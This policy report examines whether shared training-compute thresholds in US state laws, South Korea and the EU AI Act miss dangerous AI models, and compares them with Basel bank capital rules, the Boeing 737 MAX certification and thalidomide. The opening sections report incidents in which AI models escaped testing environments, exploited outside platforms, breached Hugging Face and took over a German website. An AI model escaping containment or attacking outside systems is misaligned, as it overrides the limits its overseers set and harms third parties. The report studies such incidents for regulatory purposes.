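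In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with four outside experts and released it on 18 November.

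The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), attributes the need for new rules to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends that the state expand incident reporting, which fits the view that the definition was too narrow. None of its four main proposals is a new compute threshold, though one would set baseline standards for all AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, similarly urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It leaves open which companies to cover.

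### What other regulators could have required

Four laws share the 10^26 threshold, and two of them, New York's and Illinois's, were not yet in force when the breach occurred. Illinois had enacted its law only days earlier.

| Jurisdiction | In force in July 2026? | Covers a model between 10^25 and 10^26? | Report on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No | Probably not required, whatever the models' compute |
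| South Korea | Yes, but without fines | No | Developers report on their risk management, not on each incident |
| European Union | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | Yes | Possibly required |
| New York | No, starts January 2027 | No | None possible; same definition as California |
| Illinois | No, starts January 2027 | No | None possible; same definition as California |

The shared gap exists for the Claude models but has been small so far. In 2026, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations fell below the threshold in both California and South Korea, though South Korea's other criteria could have excluded it anyway. From January 2027, such a model will also fall below the thresholds in New York and Illinois.

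For the breach, the American states share a gap in what counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena report that all three define a critical safety incident identically. From January 2027, an event that falls outside the definition in one state will therefore fall outside it in the other two, so the states will miss the same events rather than the same models. This gap comes from copied wording, and changing the compute threshold in one or two of the states would not remove it.

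The European Union was best placed to require a report. GPT-5.6 Sol is very likely above 10^25 operations, and the AI Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The breach might not meet that definition. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer, as it commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. It is less clear whether these duties cover the unreleased model, because the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market.

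It is not publicly known whether the AI Office received or acted on a report. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the breach. KQED reports that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not name them. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act would let the AI Office share the information in any report it received with the United States under a confidentiality agreement.

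Some of what OpenAI learned did reach governments by a route that involves no compute threshold. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the company was sharing lessons about safe testing with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Both bodies rely largely on voluntary cooperation with developers.

OpenAI's own rules also include a trigger based on what a model can do. Within weeks of the disclosure, the company said that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model as a result. Such a trigger can identify a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, but OpenAI designs the test and decides when a model has failed it.

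### How many models the thresholds cover

In May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, which is still the most recent public count. Even the estimates it labels confident may be off by a factor of about three in either direction. A model estimated at 4 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold of 10^26.

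None of the three models above 10^26 is a Claude model. If Anthropic released one above the threshold in 2026, it either came out after the May count or is missing from it. McCandlish's disclosure also helps explain why the count is well below Kumar and Manning's forecast. At least one leading developer kept most of its models below the threshold, so part of the shortfall is probably real rather than a gap in the list.

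Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the thresholds when SB 53 passed in September 2025. If she meant compute, this conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates, because all three models on Epoch's list were already available by then. So a year after the law passed, legislators and outside researchers disagreed about whether it covered anyone. Companies could settle the matter by releasing their own figures, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish each model's training compute, and a model below the threshold doesn't trigger a transparency report.

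### A small test

McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence that the 10^26 threshold no longer reliably covers the frontier, even though it concerns one company, because a single frontier model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is enough to show this. The disclosure cannot establish how often the threshold misses dangerous models. That would require a list of the dangerous models released in 2026, including those from developers that have disclosed nothing, and the training compute of each.

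The events of 2026 are an even weaker test of whether sharing the threshold made matters worse. California and South Korea both exclude any model below 10^26, but that follows from their using the same number and doesn't show what a different rule would have caught. The only real comparison is with Europe, which has a lower threshold. If the AI Office had found a serious danger in a model that California's law excluded, that would be evidence in favour of different thresholds. No such finding is public, but the office had been able to impose fines for only four months when McCandlish made his disclosure.

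The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they come almost entirely from companies that chose to look for them and publish what they found. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers does not mean nothing similar had happened there. Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a further, undisclosed incident from May, in which the company's agents had taken over a German website.

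## What did shared risk rules do to banks under the Basel accords?

AI laws have shared a compute threshold for about three years, too short to show the effects of sharing one. Banks have worked under shared risk rules since 1988, including during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the eurozone debt crisis that followed. Economists have since studied what banks bought, what they lost and how they measured their risks.

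Critics say shared rules can do harm in two ways. A common rule can treat a risky asset as safe, so that many banks hold too little capital against it, which is harmful even if the banks never react to one another. Similar risk models can also prompt many banks to sell at once, causing losses that the models had treated as very unlikely. This can happen even if every bank's model works well in calm markets.

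### From an 8% rule to banks' own models

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks tend to find capital expensive and would often hold less than is safe for the financial system, so regulators set a minimum.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors formed in 1974, sets the international standards for banks. According to the committee's history, its members worried in the early 1980s that capital was shrinking at the main international banks while the Latin American debt crisis made lending riskier. They also wanted to stop banks in countries with low capital requirements from gaining an unfair advantage. The 1988 accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted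 assets. *Evolution of the Basel Framework on Bank Capital Regulation* (Prakash, 2008) reports that more than 100 countries adopted the rule.

A risk weight is the factor by which a bank multiplies an asset's value when calculating the capital it must hold:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

A bank needs $8 million of capital to hold a $100 million corporate loan weighted at 100%. It needs $1.6 million for an asset of the same value weighted at 20%, and none for one weighted at zero. The same $8 million can therefore support $100 million of corporate loans or $500 million of assets weighted at 20%.

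A 1996 amendment extended the rules to the securities and currencies that banks trade, and let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against them. These models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $25 million at the 99% level, its model estimates a 1% chance of losing more than that in a day.

The second accord, Basel II, followed in 2004 and let banks use their own models for loans too. A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan it would then lose, and a common formula turns those estimates into a risk weight. Banks without approved models use standard weights, many of which depend on credit ratings. After Basel I, the rules increasingly gave banks common methods for measuring risk instead of common numbers.

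### When the common weight is wrong

The best-known example of a risk weight that was too low is the one for highly rated mortgage securities. In a securitisation, a bank pools loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The equity tranche takes the first losses, and the top-rated tranches lose money only after the layers below them have lost all their value. Rating agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to more than 80% by value of the securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit.

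*Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) explains how American regulators came to assign these securities a low weight. Until November 2001, mortgage securities not backed by a government agency had a weight of 50% or more. The Federal Reserve then tied the weight to the credit rating.

| Asset held by a US bank after the change | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 million |
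|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 0% | None |
| Securitisation tranche rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Securitisation tranche rated A | 50% | $4 million |
| Subprime mortgages held directly | 50% | $4 million |
| Corporate bonds, whatever their rating | 100% | $8 million |
| Equity tranche of a securitisation | 1,250% | $100 million |

A bank that exchanged $100 million of subprime mortgages for the same amount of AAA securities backed by such mortgages could cut its capital requirement from $4 million to $1.6 million. The securities also paid more interest than other assets with similar ratings. Between July 2007 and December 2008, an index of AAA subprime securities fell by more than 50%. A similar fall in the bank's $100 million of securities would have reduced their market value by over $50 million, when the bank was required to hold $1.6 million of capital against them.

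This was an American rule, adopted more than two years before Basel II, so only banks in the United States shared the low weight. But the Basel Committee was already proposing wide use of ratings. Seven academics warned against this in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They argued that rating agencies gave inconsistent forecasts and that outsiders could hardly observe the quality of the agencies' work. When a rule ties capital to ratings, an overly high rating lowers the capital requirement of every bank that holds the security.

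Eurozone government bonds are a clearer international case. European Union law lets banks assign a risk weight of zero to member states' bonds in domestic currency, even though the countries have different credit ratings. Under the risk-weighted rules, a bank therefore had to hold no capital against either German or Greek bonds. Investors also treated the two as nearly identical before the crisis, and their daily returns had a correlation of 0.99 between 2001 and 2006.

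*The "Greatest" Carry Trade Ever?* (Acharya and Steffen, 2014) studied what banks did when that changed. It used the bond holdings that European regulators published on five dates between March 2010 and June 2012, and estimated exposure at other times from how closely each bank's share price followed bond prices. It concluded that many banks borrowed cheaply for short periods and bought the higher-yielding bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Banks kept buying some of these bonds as the risk became obvious. Between March and December 2010, while Spanish yields were rising, foreign banks increased their holdings of Spanish government bonds by about 65%, compared with 23% for Spanish banks.

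Banks may have had motives other than the zero weight, such as a preference for their own country's bonds or pressure from their governments to buy them. Those motives could explain many purchases by banks in the five countries, but not purchases by banks elsewhere. Acharya and Steffen also found that banks with little capital and a high proportion of risk-weighted assets had more exposure to the five countries, as one would expect if the zero weight attracted them. Such banks may also have been gambling on their own survival, which is hard to separate from the effect of the rule.

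Banks in the United States, which had to hold capital against these bonds, had no significant exposure to them. This supports the case against the zero risk weight, but the low exposure could have other causes. American banks had also raised new capital after the mortgage crisis, and they had fewer opportunities to borrow against European bonds.

Better analysis might not have corrected the weight. Persaud (2013) attributes the low weights for housing loans and eurozone government bonds to political pressure. Acharya and Steffen point out that governments had a reason to keep a weight of zero, which made borrowing easier for them.

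### When every bank sells at once

In 2000, the economist Avinash Persaud described in *Sending the herd off the cliff edge* how risk models could make banks sell at the same time. He considered banks that limit their value at risk and reduce their holdings whenever they exceed the limit. This works well for one bank, but it can fail if they all do it.

Suppose that ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same shares and limit their one-day value at risk to $25 million. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, each bank's value at risk at the 99% level is 2.33 × 1% × $1 billion, or $23.3 million. The selling loop then works as follows:

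1. Bad news raises the standard deviation of daily price changes to 1.5%. Each bank's value at risk rises to $35 million, which is above its limit.
2. To return to $25 million, each bank has to cut its holding to about $715 million, so it sells $285 million of shares.
3. If only one bank sold, other investors could probably absorb the shares. Ten banks together sell $2.85 billion, which drives the price down and raises the standard deviation to, say, 2%.
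4. The limit now allows each bank to hold only $537 million, so each has to sell another $179 million. Those sales move the price again.

The loop can spread to unrelated assets. Persaud imagines banks that own both Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the technology shares pushes the banks over their limits, and they sell some of both. The two prices fall together, so the measured correlation between them rises, which raises value at risk again. Banks that own less of either asset then reach their limits and start selling too.

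Daníelsson and colleagues argue that the error is to assume a bank's actions do not affect the risk it is measuring. Market prices change when banks act on their forecasts, they note, whereas forecasting the weather does not change it. In calm periods, different investors' trades roughly cancel out, but in a crisis, investors with similar models trade in the same direction, and data from before the crisis become a poor guide to risk.

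Regulation can strengthen the loop by removing buyers. Daníelsson and colleagues report simulations by Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand in which some investors are much more willing to take risks than others. Without a limit on value at risk, these investors buy when prices fall and others want to sell. The limit reduces how much they can buy, so prices are lower, shocks are larger and last longer, and a market that would have survived without the rule can collapse. The simulations show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

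The historical examples are suggestive, but regulation played a limited part in them. In October 1998, the dollar fell about 15% in two days, from 131 to 112 yen, as banks, hedge funds and companies abandoned the same trade. The 1996 amendment had come into effect less than a year earlier, and many of the sellers were not banks. In the stock market crash of 1987, a year before the first Basel accord, many investors followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell. Investors can therefore fall into a selling loop by choosing similar strategies, even if no law requires those strategies.

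Persaud's evidence concerns contagion more than models. He counted 78 currency crashes in 72 countries since September 1992, 70% of them in three years. The crashes spread more between countries that shared investors than between countries that traded with each other. A study of institutional investors in the German stock market offers more direct evidence. According to the CFA Institute's summary (2013), much of their herding appeared unintentional and could be due to common risk measures such as value at risk. These investors also receive much of the same news, so similar trades do not prove that they used similar models.

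Value at risk can misprice assets as well as encourage joint selling. A value at risk of $1 million is consistent with a worst possible loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million. Suppose a loan has a 0.7% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. At the 99% level its value at risk is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. For two such loans that fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is about 1.4%, so their combined value at risk is the full value of one loan. The measure can therefore understate the risk of assets that rarely lose money but lose a lot when they do. Top-rated mortgage securities were such assets. *Basel Committee's fundamental review of the trading book*, a commentary on the later reforms, reports the Committee's own finding that using value at risk had left banks with materially too little capital for their trading before the crisis.

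### Did banks under one rule behave alike?

If low risk weights alone had driven banks to buy mortgage securities, most banks under the same rule should have bought many of them. Erel and colleagues tested this with the accounts of 231 American banks at the end of 2006. To estimate each bank's holdings of highly rated tranches, they took all its securities with weights of 20% or 50%, subtracted those from governments and their agencies, and added the mortgage securities in its trading accounts.

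The median bank had only 0.15% of its assets in these securities, but a few banks held far more, which raised the average to 1.13%. Among the 14 banks with large trading businesses, the average was 4.75%. Citigroup and JP Morgan Chase had the same home regulator and the same risk weights, but Citigroup had 5.8% of its assets in the securities and JP Morgan Chase had 1.1%. When Erel and colleagues also counted assets in vehicles that the banks sponsored but kept off their balance sheets, the figures rose to 10.7% and 4.3%.

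Whether a bank created securitisations itself was a better guide to its holdings. Banks that created them held an extra 1.5% of their assets in highly rated tranches, after allowing for size and other characteristics. They may have kept some tranches to reassure buyers, or held them while waiting to sell them.

Erel and colleagues also looked for signs that banks bought the securities to save capital, and found few. Banks with less capital to spare did not hold significantly more, nor did banks that had taken on more debt around the time of the 2001 rule change or those that could use their own value-at-risk models. However, banks that used off-balance-sheet vehicles, which needed even less capital, did hold more of the securities in total. These tests have little power to explain the largest holdings, because there were few large banks. Saving capital could also have been one reason some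 banks went into securitisation at all.

*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) used share prices from July 2007 to December 2008 to measure how well 164 large banks in 31 countries came through the crisis. Results varied widely, with average returns of about −85% for one quarter of the banks and −15% for another, according to Stulz's slides on the study, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* (2012).

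Beltratti and Stulz found that banks did better if they had more capital, relied more on deposits and borrowed less from short-term money markets. They found no systematic evidence that stricter regulation helped. Banks did better in countries that restricted what business they could do, but those banks had not looked safer beforehand. The restrictions may have kept them out of markets that turned out badly. The study's measures of regulation recorded supervisors' formal powers, not how actively supervisors used them.

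This study is good evidence about which banks suffered most, but it cannot rule out harm from a rule they all shared. If the accords had left every bank short of capital by the same amount, the crisis would have been worse everywhere, and a comparison between banks would not have shown the effect. Beltratti and Stulz say they did not set out to explain why the crisis happened.

Stulz also cites his work with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Robert Prilmeier, which found that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the crisis ten years later. Those that did badly in both depended on fragile funding. The rules changed a lot between the two crises, so the pattern suggests lasting differences in how banks did business.

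### Different answers for the same portfolio

The selling loop is most dangerous when banks' models respond to events in the same way. After the crisis, the Basel Committee found that the models' results varied more than supervisors wanted.

For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 international banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolio. The bank with the highest figure would have needed more than twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest, according to Business Standard. Supervisors all made banks multiply the output of their models by at least three, but some used a factor as high as 5.5. The Committee attributed about a quarter of the total variation to these multipliers. A follow-up by the Committee broadly confirmed the findings and showed that banks' results usually differed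 more for more complex positions.

For lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 major banks assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could raise or lower the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points, though the effect was smaller for most banks. Banks agreed most about companies and least about governments.

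These results count against the idea that common rules gave banks identical models, but they are weaker evidence against shared errors than they first appear. Multiplying one bank's figure by three and another's by five changes how much capital each needs, but if volatility doubles, both requirements still double, so the banks might start selling on the same day. Banks that agree on how to rank borrowers may also all place the same risky borrower near the safe end of the list. Both exercises took place after the crisis, and the hypothetical trading portfolios show how far banks' answers could differ, not how far they did in practice.

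Banks made some errors in the same direction because those errors benefited them. Lower risk estimates reduced the capital a bank needed. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, uses records of individual loans in Germany to study the introduction of banks' own credit models. It finds that banks systematically reported too little risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. Banks with quite different models can therefore make the same kind of error if the rule rewards them all for it.

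### How much of the crisis came from shared rules?

Shared rules probably made the crisis of 2007 to 2009 worse, but the evidence does not show that they were its main cause. None of these studies measures how much of the losses the rules caused.

The strongest argument against the rules is that they let large banks hold very little capital against mortgage securities. Under the 1988 accord, half of the 8% had to be Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses most reliably. Erel and colleagues consider a bank with an average risk weight of 50%, which would need Tier 1 capital equal to just 2% of its assets. Large trading banks held highly rated tranches worth 4.75% of their assets on average. If this bank held that much, a 50% fall in the tranches' value would cost it about 2.4% of its assets, more than the required minimum. Most banks held more capital than the rules required, but a 60%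 loss on all of Citigroup's tranches, including those in the vehicles, would have wiped out its shareholders' equity, which was 6.3% of its assets.

A low risk weight can cause a crisis without influencing every bank. In the last quarter of 2007, Citigroup alone wrote down $18 billion, nearly all of it because of highly rated tranches. The three largest banks in the sample held half of the sample's total. The median bank's small holdings show that the rule did not determine what banks bought, but they are weaker evidence that the financial system as a whole was safe.

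Basel II deserves only limited blame for the crisis. Wood's *Basel II backlash* reports that critics were attacking it during the crisis, before banks had fully implemented it. The credit models that Behn and colleagues studied could not have caused the American mortgage boom. The value-at-risk rules are a more plausible cause because they were older and applied to the trading that produced many of the early losses. But the evidence for the selling loop comes mostly from theory, simulations and earlier crises, and it is unclear how much of the selling in 2007 and 2008 was due to regulatory limits rather than to lenders withdrawing their money.

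The zero risk weight on government bonds is a more plausible example of a rule that spread one error across borders, but the damage came in the eurozone crisis after 2009 and cannot explain the collapse of the mortgage market. Some critics, including the legal scholar Roberta Romano, still used the accords to argue more generally for letting countries' rules differ.

### A check on the models

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept the risk weights and the banks' models but added two measures to limit the damage when the weights or models were wrong. One, the leverage ratio introduced in Basel III in 2010, requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 3% of its total assets and off-balance-sheet exposures, whatever their risk weights. A bank that held only government bonds with a risk weight of zero would need no capital under the risk-weighted rule, but $3 million for every $100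 million of bonds under the leverage ratio.

The leverage ratio has a weakness when used alone, because it requires the same capital for a safe bond as for a risky loan. A bank constrained only by the ratio therefore has a reason to choose the loan, which usually pays more. Under Basel III, a bank must meet both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital requirement. The risk weights discourage it from filling its balance sheet with risky loans, and the leverage ratio limits how far it can expand by buying assets whose risk weights are too low.

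The output floor, which the Committee added in 2017, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Once fully in effect, it keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Suppose the standard weights give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion. The bank has to use $72.5 billion, so its minimum capital at 8% rises from $4 billion to $5.8 billion.

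The floor addresses banks' understatement of their risks, but it does not correct any mistake in the standard weights, which now matter more for a bank that reaches the floor. The Committee's reforms also aimed to reduce the variation between banks that its 2013 exercises had revealed. Less variation makes capital ratios easier to compare and limits understatement, but by Persaud's argument some variation is useful because it keeps banks from all selling at the same time.

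Countries have been slower to adopt the output floor than the leverage ratio. The European Union began phasing it in during January 2025, with the full 72.5% due in 2030, and the United Kingdom scheduled its version to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed theirs in 2023, then agreed to revise it after banks objected. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* compares national versions of the final reforms, including the output floor, and finds that they differ materially. International banks therefore have to comply with several versions of the same standard.

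## How far does the banking evidence apply to AI thresholds?

Only part of the banking evidence applies to AI. A shared compute threshold can lead regulators in many countries to misjudge the same models, much as the zero risk weight led regulators to misjudge Greek bonds. But AI has no clear counterpart to banks driving down prices by all selling at once.

### Capital requirements and compute thresholds

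A risk weight sets how much capital a bank must hold, so a weight that is too low leaves the bank less able to survive a loss. A compute threshold only determines which models and developers the rules cover. In California, New York and Illinois, those rules concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. They do not require developers to set money aside to cover any harm.

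The harm from missing a dangerous model depends on how likely an examination was to get it fixed. Suppose a threshold misses 20% of dangerous models, and examining a dangerous model leads the developer to fix it 30% of the time. The misses leave an extra 6% of dangerous models unfixed. If examinations led to a fix 80% of the time, the same threshold would leave an extra 16% unfixed. A gap shared by regulators' thresholds therefore matters less under a light transparency law than under the EU AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models and reduce their risks.

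When banks sell assets together, each sale lowers the value of what the others hold and can force them to sell too. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations does not make its rivals' models more dangerous or force its rivals to act. It might publish a training method that needs less compute, and if rivals used it, more dangerous models would fit below the threshold. This would erode the threshold faster, but over months, and without a loop in which each firm's response worsens the others' position.

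A missed model is like a mispriced asset in that all regulators using the common rule treat something risky as safe, and the mistake does not appear in their routine records. The zero risk weight may also have encouraged banks to buy more of the bonds whose risk it understated. A compute threshold would have a similar effect only if developers chose to build models that stay below it.

### Do developers train to the threshold?

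Developers have some reason to stay below a threshold. Clark predicted in 2024 that crossing either the American or the European threshold would mean spending a lot of time with government agencies. The duties also begin all at once when a model crosses the threshold, whereas a bank's capital requirement rises gradually as the bank buys more of an asset. If developers were avoiding the threshold, models should cluster just below it, with a gap just above.

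Public data show no such pattern. Epoch AI gives two examples of models known to be just under 10^25 operations, Yi Lightning and Meta's Llama 3 70B, but neither is good evidence of avoidance. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, well short of the threshold. Meta then trained the larger Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold compute.

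However, the data are too imprecise to rule out avoidance. Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, and errors that large would spread out and hide a cluster of models just below 10^26. Researchers would need developers' own compute totals to find one.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 is the best evidence of that kind, and it does not suggest avoidance. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company said that many of its frontier models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A developer trying to stay just under the threshold would have no reason to stop so far below it. The post adds that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder behind the disclosure, clarified that the totals already include reinforcement learning and other post-training, so counting those stages would not push the models over California's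 threshold.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold of 10^25 that it has proposed since June could affect it more than most. A company that had kept its models small to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose this.

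Ordinary commercial motives are enough to explain why developers train models efficiently. Chips are expensive, a smaller model costs less to run for each customer, and a shorter training run leaves more computing power for experiments. By comparison, a large developer that already has one model above 10^26 operations avoids only a few reports under California's law by keeping another model below that threshold.

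The European threshold brings heavier duties for each model above it, but the leading developers would have to give up most of their training compute to stay under 10^25. The temptation to stay under should be strongest for a smaller developer whose best model would otherwise end up slightly above that level. The European Commission could still designate the model or change the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in 2025 that the success of DeepSeek's efficient model had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

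A recent debate about limits on pre-training loss, rather than compute, provides something closer to a developer's statement that a common limit would shape training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which a company would not cross until it could sufficiently understand and monitor its models' behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss does not measure.

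Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so his prediction shows that a leading developer takes this kind of adaptation seriously. But Pachocki's limits would create more pressure to adapt than a compute threshold does, because they would stop a company from going further, while a threshold only adds duties. Switching to reinforcement learning also wouldn't avoid California's threshold, which counts that compute. No developer seems to have said publicly that a legal threshold affected the size of a training run. Developers could reproduce part of the banking feedback by designing models to stay under a shared threshold, but there is no good evidence that they have.

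### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is closer to AI oversight than bank capital rules are, because regulators must decide which parts of a product to examine. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A key contributor was a new function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so one false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

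The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other authorities relied heavily on its work. Patrick Ky, head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), said that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). EASA concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that nobody had adequately identified the flight-control function MCAS to the agency as new or critical.

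A shared rule also made the problem easier to miss. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, criticises the Changed Product Rule in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Authorities had harmonised this rule, which requires a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft to reassess the parts it changes and any parts those changes affect. The sensor was unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, so the rule did not cover it, even though MCAS depended on it.

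The Changed Product Rule resembles a compute threshold more closely than a risk weight does, because it determines what regulators examine. Any authority that applied it the same way would have left out the same sensor. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied, so following them more carefully would not have brought the sensor into the review. Members of the team recommended that authorities also examine parts that affect a change.

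But the common rule was only part of the problem. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without updating all of its safety documents. Information about MCAS was also removed from a draft manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand the system. JATR found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were therefore relying on a regulator that lacked information about the system. AI regulators face a similar risk when they all use the compute totals that developers report.

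Brazil's review partly caught the problem. In January 2018, ANAC, the country's civil aviation agency, published an evaluation that required pilots to train on MCAS before flying the aircraft there. The FAA's training guidelines did not mention MCAS. The FAA acknowledged this to The Washington Post but argued that existing procedures covered such failures (reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Brazil still approved the aircraft, and its published statement does not mention the danger of relying on one sensor. Its training requirement did not protect passengers on Indonesian or Ethiopian airlines.

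After the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, and EASA adopted them the same day. The second crash came four months later, on 10 March. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Because other regulators could act independently, they grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, but only after both crashes.

EASA then spent more than 20 months reviewing the aircraft independently. It found that damage to a bundle of wires could also push the nose down without a command from the pilots, so it required Boeing to separate the wires. It also banned certain high-precision approaches because simulator tests had not sufficiently shown that they were safe after sensor failures.

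EASA's findings show the value of a second examination, but not necessarily of a different rule. Boeing's wiring broke a rule that already applied when regulators first approved the aircraft. EASA also knew about the crashes, had much longer to investigate and worked with the FAA, so hindsight and extra effort may explain what EASA found as much as its independence does.

### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and eventually reached 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Doctors often prescribed it for morning sickness before anyone knew it caused severe birth defects. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of affected children at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide.

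In 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. Her supervisors expected an easy case, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey refused to approve the drug without better evidence, despite constant pressure from the company (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*).

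Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. She found too few trial reports, and most of those relied on doctors' testimonials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*. In December 1960, a British medical journal published reports of nerve inflammation in patients taking the drug. The reports increased her doubts and led her to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus. Doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the birth defects in November 1961, and the company withdrew its application the following April.

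The United States was only partly protected from thalidomide, with 17 recorded cases of birth defects. The company had already given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for testing, and those doctors had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women.

Thalidomide is a good example of why acceptance by many countries may be weak evidence that a product is safe, but it is a poor case for comparing different rules with a common one. West Germany had no effective drug laws or regulatory oversight, so its acceptance of the drug was not the judgment of a second careful regulator. The closest AI comparison is between a country that examines powerful models and one that does not, rather than between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26.

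Luck also played a part. Under American law, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Kelsey had no backlog because this was only her second application. She also learned about the nerve damage from a country where people were already taking the drug. A cautious regulator can benefit from evidence gathered in other countries, but people there bear the risk.

### The cost of separate decisions

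Both cases are famous because greater caution turned out to be right. When a strict regulator delays a useful drug, the people harmed by the delay are harder to identify. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that 13 of the 14 important medicines it examined had been available in at least one other country before the United States. Propranolol, a major advance in treating high blood pressure, reached British patients more than seven years before American ones.

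Propranolol is a beta blocker. Econlib reports that beta blockers were available to heart attack survivors in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976. The FDA worried that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics said the drugs could save at least 10,000 lives a year and that this outweighed the risk. Their estimate depends on how many patients would have received the drugs, but the delay could clearly have led to many deaths.

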